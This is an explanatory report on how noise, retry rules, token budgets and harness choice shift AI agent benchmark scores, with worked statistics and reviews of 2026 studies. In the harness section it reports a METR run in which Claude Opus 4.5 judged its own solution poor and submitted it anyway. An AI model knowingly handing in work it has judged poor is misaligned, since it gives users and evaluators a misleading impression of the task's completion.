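*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of within-task variation so far. The researchers ran three open models in two harnesses and at two temperatures on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times each, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a single configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points.

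Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. Small differences in how servers round and group calculations can still change a word, and hardware adds further variation. On one Django task, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures, which is why Miller advises against it. One model's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at a lower temperature in the same harness.

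Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. The calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it applies to accuracy on the benchmark. A claim about coding in general would need more evidence.

Results on a single task can vary far more between runs than a benchmark average does, because most of the variation cancels out in the average. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 scenarios. Half of the scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others, but the standard deviation of the overall index was only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

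A team that cares about one job doesn't benefit from that averaging. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation across identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

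### Related tasks

The standard error formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one text or take many tasks from one software project. A model that misunderstands the text may get all of its questions wrong. If m tasks share each source and their results have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points before correcting for questions that share a passage and 1.34 points after.

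In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates, where only details such as names and numbers change. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The correlation within a template was 0.74, which implies that the 100 problems from 10 templates carry about as much information as 13 independent ones.

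Tasks from the same project in SWE-bench Verified are much less alike, with a correlation of only about 0.04. But the benchmark has just 12 projects, and even a weak correlation matters when m is large. If the 500 tasks were spread evenly over the projects, the formula would widen the 3.5-point margin to between 5 and 6 points for generalising to other Python projects. The real spread is uneven, which probably widens the margin further. With so few projects, the correction is hard to estimate from one model's results. Qiu found that when 40 tasks came from two projects, a bootstrap over whole projects produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 53% of the time. Qiu suggests estimating the correlation from other models' published results on the same benchmark.

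### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Most readers want to know whether one model is better than another. If the models ran different tasks, or if only their overall scores are available, the variances add:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

If both ran the same tasks, an evaluator can take the difference d(i) between their grades on each task i and compute the standard error of the average difference directly:

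SE(A − B) = √(Σ (d(i) − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

where d̄ is the average of the differences. This paired error is smaller whenever the models tend to find the same tasks hard, because the luck of getting easy or hard tasks then affects both and partly cancels.

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 77% on the same 500 tasks, with one run each. From the scores alone, the 95% interval for A's lead is −2.1 to 8.1 points. The results for each task allow a paired interval, which can differ even when the scores are the same. If A alone solved 30 tasks and B alone solved 15, the paired interval is 0.4 to 5.6 points, and A is probably better. If A alone solved 47 and B alone solved 32, the interval is −0.5 to 6.5 points, and either model could be better.

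The second case is more typical. Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one run each, the paired standard error is usually about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. For a model that scores 80% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 points, so a lead under about 3.5 points is not significant. Most of the error that remains after pairing is run-to-run noise, so more runs are more useful for comparing two similar models than for estimating one model's general ability. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that at a score of 50%, a lead must be 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many runs.

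Even with repeated runs, a small number of tasks limits what a test can detect. Miller calculates that the smallest lead a 198-question test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one run and 7.5 with ten. These figures contain a small arithmetic error, because under Miller's stated assumptions the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9. The corrected leads are 12.9 and 6.8 points, and unlimited runs would only reduce the smallest detectable lead to about 5.7 points.

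Epoch AI ran into this limit when it tested different prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond. Its averages ranged from 74% to 80% but were not statistically distinguishable. By Wang's rule, a 6-point gap between two single runs would barely be significant even if Epoch AI had picked those two settings in advance. These were instead the lowest and highest of several settings, and chance alone tends to widen the gap between extremes. Epoch AI also saw variation of about this size when it kept the implementation the same. The test was too small to rule out that prompts change scores by several points.

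A paired comparison requires each model's result on every task. A release announcement with one percentage per model doesn't include these results, but some benchmarks publish them. SWE-bench's public records list which tasks each submitted system solved, and both Qiu and Wang used them. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the coding benchmark DeepSWE publishes four outcomes per task, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five public attempts at each task for its leaderboard. Repeated results also reveal differences in reliability. Princeton researchers point out in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that of two models with identical accuracy, one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails different ones each time. Only the first model's failures are predictable enough for a user to work around.

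## Retries, multiple attempts and token budgets

Evaluators who run each task several times must decide how to combine the results into one score. They can average the attempts, count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, or require every attempt to succeed. They also decide how long an attempt may last and whether the model may answer again after a mistake.

A hypothetical model makes five independent attempts at each of 100 tasks. It always solves 40 of them, has a 50% chance of solving each of another 20 on any attempt, and never solves the remaining 40.

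| Measure | What counts | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, averaged over five runs | Every attempt counts separately | 50% |
| pass@5 | At least one attempt succeeds | 59.4% |
| Success in all five (pass^5) | Every attempt succeeds | 40.6% |
| Majority vote | The most common answer is right | 50% to 56.9% |
| Best of five | The answer picked by a second model is right | 50% if it picks at random, 59.4% if it picks perfectly |

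Only the 20 uncertain tasks make a difference. All five attempts at such a task fail with probability 1/32, so pass@5 adds 20 × 31/32, or 19.4 tasks, to the 40 certain ones. All five succeed with the same probability, so a score that requires five successes adds only 0.6 tasks. In a majority vote, the right answer needs three of the five votes if the model always makes the same mistake, but only two if its mistakes all differ.

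With pass@5, the evaluator uses the answer key to find the successful attempt. Users don't have the key, so they may have five answers without knowing which one is right. A majority vote gives them a single answer, but it only works when answers can be matched, and two correct repairs to a program may not share a line. Best-of-n selection, in which a verifier such as a second model or a set of tests chooses among n answers, works on programs too. But *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that these verifiers accept some wrong answers, so the final score usually falls short of pass@n.

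A model can also submit several answers within one attempt, with its earlier answers still in view. Under oracle feedback, the harness reports whether each answer is correct. Without feedback, the model must decide whether to continue. These submissions are not independent, because the model may learn from a mistake or repeat it.

Readers can't work out the other measures from pass@1. A second model that solves each of the 100 tasks half the time also scores 50%, but it would score 96.9% on pass@5 and 3.1% if all five attempts had to succeed.

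### Estimating pass@k

In practice, evaluators make n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the c successes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard estimator for one task:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only failed ones. The fraction C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all failed. With 3 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, the fraction is 21/252, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The evaluator then averages the estimates over tasks.

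A simpler method puts the observed success rate, 0.3, into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 83.2%. Estimates made this way are too low on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

For a task solved in c of n attempts, the matching estimator for success in all k attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k). *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced this estimator and called the measure pass^k. The estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used (c/n)^k instead, which is too high on average. With that formula, the paper's table lists a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that solved 68 of the 507 tasks, or 13.4%, in all 20 attempts.

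### How the measure changes the ranking

Li and colleagues tested 18 models on office work such as changing bookings and processing refunds. The results for four of them show how far the measures can diverge. The last column is the share of tasks the model solved in every attempt.

| Model | pass@1 | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
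| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are less than a point apart on pass@1, but Kimi K3 leads by 23 points on the share of tasks solved at least once, and GPT-6 Astra leads by 32 points on the share solved every time. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) found a similar difference on auditing tasks. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 29% and 28% of single attempts, but Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 18% of the tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi K3 passed no task in all eight.

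*τ-bench* associates pass@k with discovering solutions and pass^k, which requires success in all k attempts, with reliability. Pass@k suits programming tasks where good tests can identify the working attempt. In customer service, an agent usually gets one chance at each request, so pass@1 gives the share it would handle correctly. Pass^k also helps show which requests a company could safely hand over. Princeton's HAL leaderboard lists a consistency score beside accuracy. On airline service tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13 points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their consistency was almost the same.

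Both measures describe future use only under certain conditions. In *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model solved 19 of 25 banking tasks at least once in eight attempts and none of them all eight times. The paper notes that pass^k is the probability that k new attempts will all succeed only if the attempts are independent and the test setup stays fixed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model could do after further training. A gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows only that the model can produce solutions it doesn't produce consistently, which may be a reason to train it further.

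### What developers count as one attempt

According to Meta's methodology note for Muse Spark, every model gets one attempt per problem unless otherwise specified. One exception is ZeroBench, a set of 100 questions about images, where Meta reports pass@5 because the benchmark's leaderboard does. It uses pass@2 on ARC-AGI-2 for a similar reason. On SWE-bench Verified, Meta averages 15 attempts, which only makes the pass@1 score steadier. Multiple attempts in the same report can therefore be either extra chances to solve a problem or repeated measurements of the same score.

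Meta reports results from a "Contemplating" mode separately. In this mode, a harness has the model generate solutions, refine them over several rounds and combine them into one final answer. Only that answer is graded, so the result can count as pass@1 even though the model produced many drafts. Reporting these results separately helps readers avoid comparing them with results from ordinary single responses, but Meta doesn't state how many drafts or tokens the mode used.

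In its March 2026 note for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Google states that all Gemini scores are "single attempt (pass @1)" unless noted, with no majority voting or parallel computing during the test. In the May note for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google still defines a single attempt but labels the scores only as pass@1. The meaning is probably the same, though the two terms haven't always been interchangeable. On an older results page, *Enhanced reasoning*, Google DeepMind labels all Gemini scores pass@1 but also defines a "multiple attempts" setting, in which the system may choose among candidate answers.

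For Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google again uses pass@1 by default but leaves out the sentence about parallel computing. That sentence would hardly fit, because Google described an earlier version of Deep Think as exploring and combining several solutions at once, in a passage that the software developer Willison quotes. On CMT-Benchmark, a physics test, Google reports pass@8 for every model, and each of Deep Think's eight answers may itself draw on several parallel solutions.

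Many research papers provide less detail than these notes. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that researchers often report only pass@1, often base it on a single run, and rarely state the number of runs.

### Retries after errors and retries after wrong answers

A retry can follow either a technical failure, such as a lost connection, or a wrong answer. Suppose a tenth of the attempts in the 100-task example crash for reasons unrelated to the task. If crashes count as failures, the model's expected score drops from 50% to 45%. Rerunning the crashed attempts brings it back to 50%, and the test still measures single attempts. Retrying after wrong answers turns it into a test with several attempts. One retry after each wrong answer raises the score to 55%, and unlimited retries raise it to 60%.

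Li and colleagues repeated a request to a model up to five times, but only when the server returned one of three temporary error codes, so the model did not get another attempt after a mistake. System errors that ended an attempt counted as failures.

Some failures are harder to classify, such as an empty response, which may mean that the model used up its tokens before answering. In the Deep Think note, Google left out Claude Opus 4.6's results on two science and mathematics contests because of empty responses, and GPT-5.2's results on programming contests because of connection timeouts. That was fairer than reporting zeros, although readers can't tell whether the model caused the empty responses.

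A retry here means that the harness lets the model answer again after the hidden grader has rejected its answer. A model that runs its own tests and fixes its code before submitting is still on the same attempt. A report needs to state which events triggered a retry, how many retries the evaluator allowed, what the model was told about the failure, and how the evaluator scored an attempt once the retries ran out. If the report omits the trigger, readers can't tell a single-attempt score from a pass@k score.

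### The UK AI Security Institute's study of inference compute

A larger token budget also gives a model more chances to find and correct its mistakes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, measured the effect of token budgets and repeated submissions. Inference compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training.

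Their main experiment covered three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The five benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierMath, HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions from many fields). The researchers added earlier data from two cybersecurity tests, a set of 71 hacking puzzles and a single 32-step attack on a simulated company network. This brought the totals to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

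In the main experiment, all models used the same simple harness and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but an attempt ended early if a second model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced earlier steps with a summary so that the model could continue. Token budgets ran from 5 million per attempt on HLE to 50 million on the hacking puzzles and 100 million on the network attack. The researchers reran any attempt in which a single response took more than 90 minutes, so very slow responses did not count as failures.

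Each model had five attempts at each task in each of two conditions. With oracle feedback, the harness showed the model whether its answer was correct, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench, and stopped after a fully correct answer. Without feedback, the harness only confirmed that it had saved the answer. The cybersecurity tests also allowed five attempts per task, but only with oracle feedback.

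The table shows gains in percentage points, averaged across the six models in the main experiment. The budget gain on HealthBench is instead in the benchmark's own points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
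| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

The budget gain compares the tested budget with the top of the usual range and pools the two feedback conditions. The resubmission gains compare the first answer with the best result after any number of answers. The budget and resubmission gains overlap, so they can't be added.

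Larger budgets helped most on FrontierMath and HLE, though the effect varied greatly between models. They added little on the two coding benchmarks, where the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, almost every attempt ended because the model was repeating itself, so the result is weak evidence of what a model could do if it actually used 10 million tokens. On the hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a cyber risk finding from a smaller budget would have understated their abilities.

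Resubmission helped on every benchmark. Oracle feedback made the largest difference on HLE, where models needed 12 or 13 answers to get most of the gain. Its effect on eventual success was statistically significant on HLE and SWE-bench Pro but not on the other three.

Even the gains without feedback reflect somewhat generous scoring, because the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

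McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that shared the same total budget, giving credit if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on HLE and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. The gain was 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.8 points each on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. Tasks that require a long series of steps benefit less from splitting, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress.

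### Why a fixed budget can hide progress

A larger token budget does not help a model that has run out of useful approaches. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while later models' scores generally kept rising with larger budgets. The researchers interpret this as a sign that newer models make better use of extra compute on tasks that reward longer search.

They split the improvement into three parts: reach (whether a model solved a task in at least two attempts), reliability on the tasks within reach, and the number of tokens needed. According to their regressions, reach on tasks of average difficulty rose from the oldest model to the newest by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the hacking puzzles, but by less than 4 on SWE-bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark they analysed except HealthBench. The newest model needed about a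 quarter as many tokens as the oldest on hacking puzzles it could solve, but there was no clear saving on FrontierMath or HLE.

Suppose an old model scores 30% with either 1 million or 10 million tokens, while a new one scores 35% with 1 million and 60% with 10 million. The improvement is 5 points at the smaller budget and 30 at the larger. This is why McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched token budgets over a wide range.

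Their data show this pattern only on some benchmarks. Once models began to solve tasks, newer ones improved clearly faster with additional tokens on the hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but the relationship was weak on the other three benchmarks they analysed. Newer models also benefited less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts of 1 million tokens each than with one attempt of 10 million. A test that gives models many short attempts could therefore also hide progress.

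The study was also limited to one harness and deliberately simple methods, so better-designed harnesses might score higher with the same budgets. It used subsets of up to 100 tasks for most benchmarks, and its absolute scores are not comparable with published ones. The FrontierMath subset had only 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain from a larger budget there is about 1.4 tasks. Those 12 tasks come from the public set, which may have leaked into the newer models' training data. The main experiment's comparisons across model generations use only six models.

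### When oracle feedback resembles real use

Oracle feedback is realistic when a real user would get the same information. An attacker can often see whether an exploit opened the system, a programmer can run code, and a mathematician working in Lean can have a computer check a proof. In such cases, a score without feedback may understate what a person could achieve with the model. But a failed exploit may alert defenders or crash the target, so a test that allows hundreds of tries without these consequences can exaggerate an attacker's chances.

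Software repair falls in between. Developers usually have some tests, but not the hidden ones that determine a benchmark score. A harness that reports the hidden result after each submission gives the model information that a developer fixing a new bug wouldn't have.

When nobody knows the answer to a research question, nobody can tell a model whether each of its answers is right. HLE imitates such questions, but its creators know the answers. The 25-point gain with oracle feedback therefore overstates how much repeated attempts would help a researcher. The 9-point gain without feedback is a closer estimate, but it still depends on an answer key to pick out the correct submission.

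Feedback can also make a test meaningless. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses a new option each time will succeed by the fourth try. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from HLE for this reason. Grader errors also matter more as submissions accumulate. If a grader accepts a share e of wrong answers, the chance that it accepts at least one of N independent wrong answers is 1 − (1 − e)^N. McFadyen and colleagues checked their HLE grader against two stronger models and found one false acceptance among 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, the chance of at least one false acceptance is about 0.5% after 10 wrong answers and 5% after 100, which is too small to explain the gains they measured.

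### Scores as curves over budget

Evaluators can avoid choosing a single budget by reporting the score at every budget up to the largest one they tested. For N attempts, McFadyen and colleagues define the curve as

S(b) = (1/N) × Σ s(i) × 1[t(i) ≤ b]

where s(i) is the final credit for attempt i, t(i) is the number of tokens the model had used when it first earned that credit, and the bracketed term is 1 if t(i) is within budget b and 0 otherwise. One set of long runs is enough to draw the whole curve. The lower part is only approximate for models that know their budget, because a model with less to spend might work differently.

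The slope of the curve at the largest token budget shows whether the test stopped too early. The researchers called a curve nearly flat if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, none of the six models' curves was nearly flat on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, even though the last increase in budget had added little.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses PASS@(k, T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may take at most T rounds of interaction. This measure distinguishes ten attempts of 100 rounds from one attempt of 1,000 rounds, which can produce different scores even though the total number of rounds allowed is the same.

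Readers can rarely place a published score on such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources, including model reports, papers and leaderboards, and found that 69% did not state a token budget, 77% did not state a time limit and 46% did not state the number of submissions per attempt. Some of those tests may have had no such limits, but the evaluators could have said so.

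## The harness around the model and how far it moves the score

Two evaluators can give a model the same tasks, number of attempts and token budget and still get different scores because they use different harnesses. A harness can't give a model knowledge it lacks, but it can prevent other failures, such as forgetting an instruction or stopping halfway through an answer.

### How each part can change the result

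The prompt tells the model how to approach the task. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long jobs, according to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). The list can stop a model from submitting work with steps missing, but it can also do harm. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 worked through a four-step plan in Claude Code, found at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

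In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) measured the effect of a plan. They built a small harness whose parts they could switch off one at a time, and ran two open models in it on 107 medical tasks, from calculating risk scores to resolving insurance denials in a web browser. Without the plan that the harness normally displayed at every turn, GPT-OSS-120B stopped after a median of 63 turns on the browser tasks instead of 176.5, and its success rate fell from 18% to about zero. The other model, Qwen3.6-35B, did equally well on those tasks with or without the plan.

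Tools determine which actions the model can take and how it must request them. Wang and colleagues hid the tools behind a search function, so the model had to find a tool and then start it through a separate command. In 95 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks, Qwen found the tools but called them directly by name, which the harness rejected. Qwen recovered and got the same score, but used three times as many tokens. GPT-OSS-120B scored lower on all four kinds of task. But a strong model may need very few tools. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, and Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on 45 hard coding problems.

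Context compression, in which the harness summarises older steps, matters when the record of a task becomes longer than the model can read at once. With a limit of about 65,000 tokens and no summaries, Qwen reached the limit in 67 of 72 browser attempts, and its success rate fell from 44% to 5%. But Wang and colleagues found that at the models' normal, larger limits, commercial and open-source harnesses summarised in only 2% to 5% of attempts, so compression can't explain much of the difference between harnesses on shorter tasks. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), which varied parts of a coding harness over 176 settings, found that context management lets attempts run longer without changing much about how the model works.

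Liu and Han give the clearest example of error recovery. When a model's response reaches a length limit mid-sentence, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode, an open-source harness, does not. On 445 coding tasks with the model Qwen3.8-27B, 34 OpenCode attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. Raising the length limit on the affected tasks increased the successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This supports the explanation that cut-off responses lowered OpenCode's score, but the increase was not statistically significant.

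Self-checking lets a model correct a bad answer before submitting it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, read the logs of several harnesses. Terminus-2, a general harness that works with any developer's models, took models from plan to execution to completion with no built-in step for checking and correcting, while Claude Code and Codex let them go back and revise. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a harness with automatic checks caught test commands that had run no tests, edits that had not been applied, and repairs that broke working functions. The model could then fix these problems using what it already knew.

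Finally, the stopping rule determines whether the model gets to answer. ZeroClaw, one of the harnesses in Wang and colleagues' comparison, hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of Qwen's 96 attempts at the calculation tasks. On calculation and record search, changing the harness changed the share of attempts that produced an answer by up to 54 points. On questions that the model answered under every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Much of the harness effect on those tasks therefore came from whether the model produced an answer.

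A harness can also do so much of the task that the model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of downloading trade records from an unreliable server, in which the harness handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left those decisions to the model and graded the records against the true ones, because the old grader had mostly checked their format. On the revised test, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

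### Large differences between harnesses

Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Both gaps are well above the 2 to 6 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between the best and worst of ten identical runs. They are maximums, though, so a typical change of harness would move the score less.

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) has even larger gaps on its 50-task SWE-bench Verified Mini. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with HAL's generalist harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both drops are 34 points, or 17 tasks, which is too many to attribute to chance even on such a small test. But SWE-agent was designed for repairing code, while the generalist harness has to work on many kinds of benchmark, so the gap mostly shows how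 far a poorly suited harness can lower a score.

On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in Scale's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The 9.5-point difference is almost twice the spread among the six leading models in the standard harness, whose scores ranged from 41.0% to 45.9%.

Other benchmarks show a similar range. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists GPT-5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex, although different teams may have submitted those results. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of office work in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point across four harnesses. *OfficePrism* (2026) ran ten models in five harnesses, and the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 points.

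Some of these gaps may come from faulty connections between the harness and the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. A reader who saw only the lower score might blame the harness for the evaluator's failure to connect it properly.

### Small differences between harnesses

Vats and Golev found much smaller differences in pass rates across two models and three harnesses. They used 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro and kept the main instructions largely the same in every harness, which removed one possible source of variation.

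| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000–37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000–843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.15–1.55 million |

The largest gap in pass rates is 8 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18, so the study can't rule out a substantial effect. The 40-fold difference in tokens looks much more certain, but part of it may arise because Goose counts tokens differently. Goose's total works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for a harness that resends its instructions and the earlier steps every time. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause.

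Liu and Han found a smaller difference in cost. On the 45 hard tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in pass rate. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cheapest and most expensive harnesses were within 10% of each other. Such differences arise partly because Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800.

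Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and repeated their runs without changing anything. On the 45 hard tasks, two identical runs gave different results on a median of 13% of the tasks. Two runs of the same model in different harnesses also differed on 13%, and two different models in the same harness differed on 26%. On the larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses.

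Their results also show that a single run can mislead. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three harnesses in the first run. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. But of the 45 hard tasks, it solved 27 in OpenCode both times, and only 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. The harness made a real difference for some models, but which harness was better depended on the model.

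METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own simpler harnesses by measuring each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's harness in 50.7% of statistical resamples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens, but quadrupling its token budget barely changed the estimate. One reason the products did no better may be that people normally use them interactively. In many runs, GPT-5 in Codex ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

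These results conflict less than they seem to. Many of the largest gaps involve a generalist harness, a very simple one, or one built for a rival's model, while the small gaps mostly come from harnesses that suit the task reasonably well. Fit can't be the whole explanation, because mini-SWE-agent scored close to Claude Code in Liu and Han's tests but far below Codex on Terminal-Bench. There is also no simple rule about which models are sensitive to the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites evidence that weaker models depend more on it, yet Claude Opus 4.8 varied most in *PolyWorkBench*.

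### The argument that the harness matters more than the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks and among frontier models of comparable ability, the choice of harness often moves the score more than the choice of model. They reason that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but the harness determines whether the model detects them in time. However, a capable model may be able to run its own checks through a plain command line, which could explain why very simple harnesses sometimes do so well.

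They write B(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H, and split the variance of the scores into three parts:

Var(B) = variance of the model averages + variance of the harness averages + interaction

The interaction is whatever remains after adding up the two separate effects. It is large when a harness helps some models much more than others. An invented grid shows how the split works:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
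|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Model B | 56% | 60% | 58% |
| Average | 53% | 65% | 59% |

Each model's average is 1 point from the overall average of 59%, so the model part of the variance is 1² = 1. Each harness's average is 6 points away, so the harness part is 6² = 36. If the effects simply added up, model A would score 59 + 1 + 6 = 66% in harness 2, but it scores 70%. The other three scores also differ from their predicted values by 4 points, so the interaction part is 4² = 16. The total variance is 53, of which the model accounts for 2%, the harness for 68% and the interaction for 30%.

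The ranking also reverses, with model B leading by 6 points in harness 1 and model A leading by 10 in harness 2. In a two-by-two grid, this happens exactly when the interaction effect (4 points here) is larger than the model effect (1 point). The size of the harness effect doesn't matter, because adding another 10 points to both models' scores in harness 2 would leave the gap between them unchanged.

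In HAL's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored 34 points lower in the generalist harness than in SWE-agent, but Sonnet led by 22 points in each. A reader who compared Sonnet's 34% in the generalist harness with GPT-5's 46% in SWE-agent would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 did better.

A large harness effect makes it unsafe to compare scores from different harnesses, but only a large interaction between model and harness casts doubt on a ranking from a single standard harness. It is therefore a little misleading to add the two together, as Zhang and colleagues do in stating their thesis.

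### How well the evidence supports it

Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard examples come from very different sources. The SWE-bench Pro scores are from a leaderboard run by Morph, which sells a code-search tool called WarpGrep, and another example is the gain of about 2 points from adding that tool. For Grok 4, they compare 58.6% in SWE-agent with a range of "72–75%" in xAI's own harness. One entry gives a final score of 76.4% with no starting score, and several don't name the model. The HAL results cover 50 tasks, while Epoch AI's come from the much larger SWE-bench Verified.

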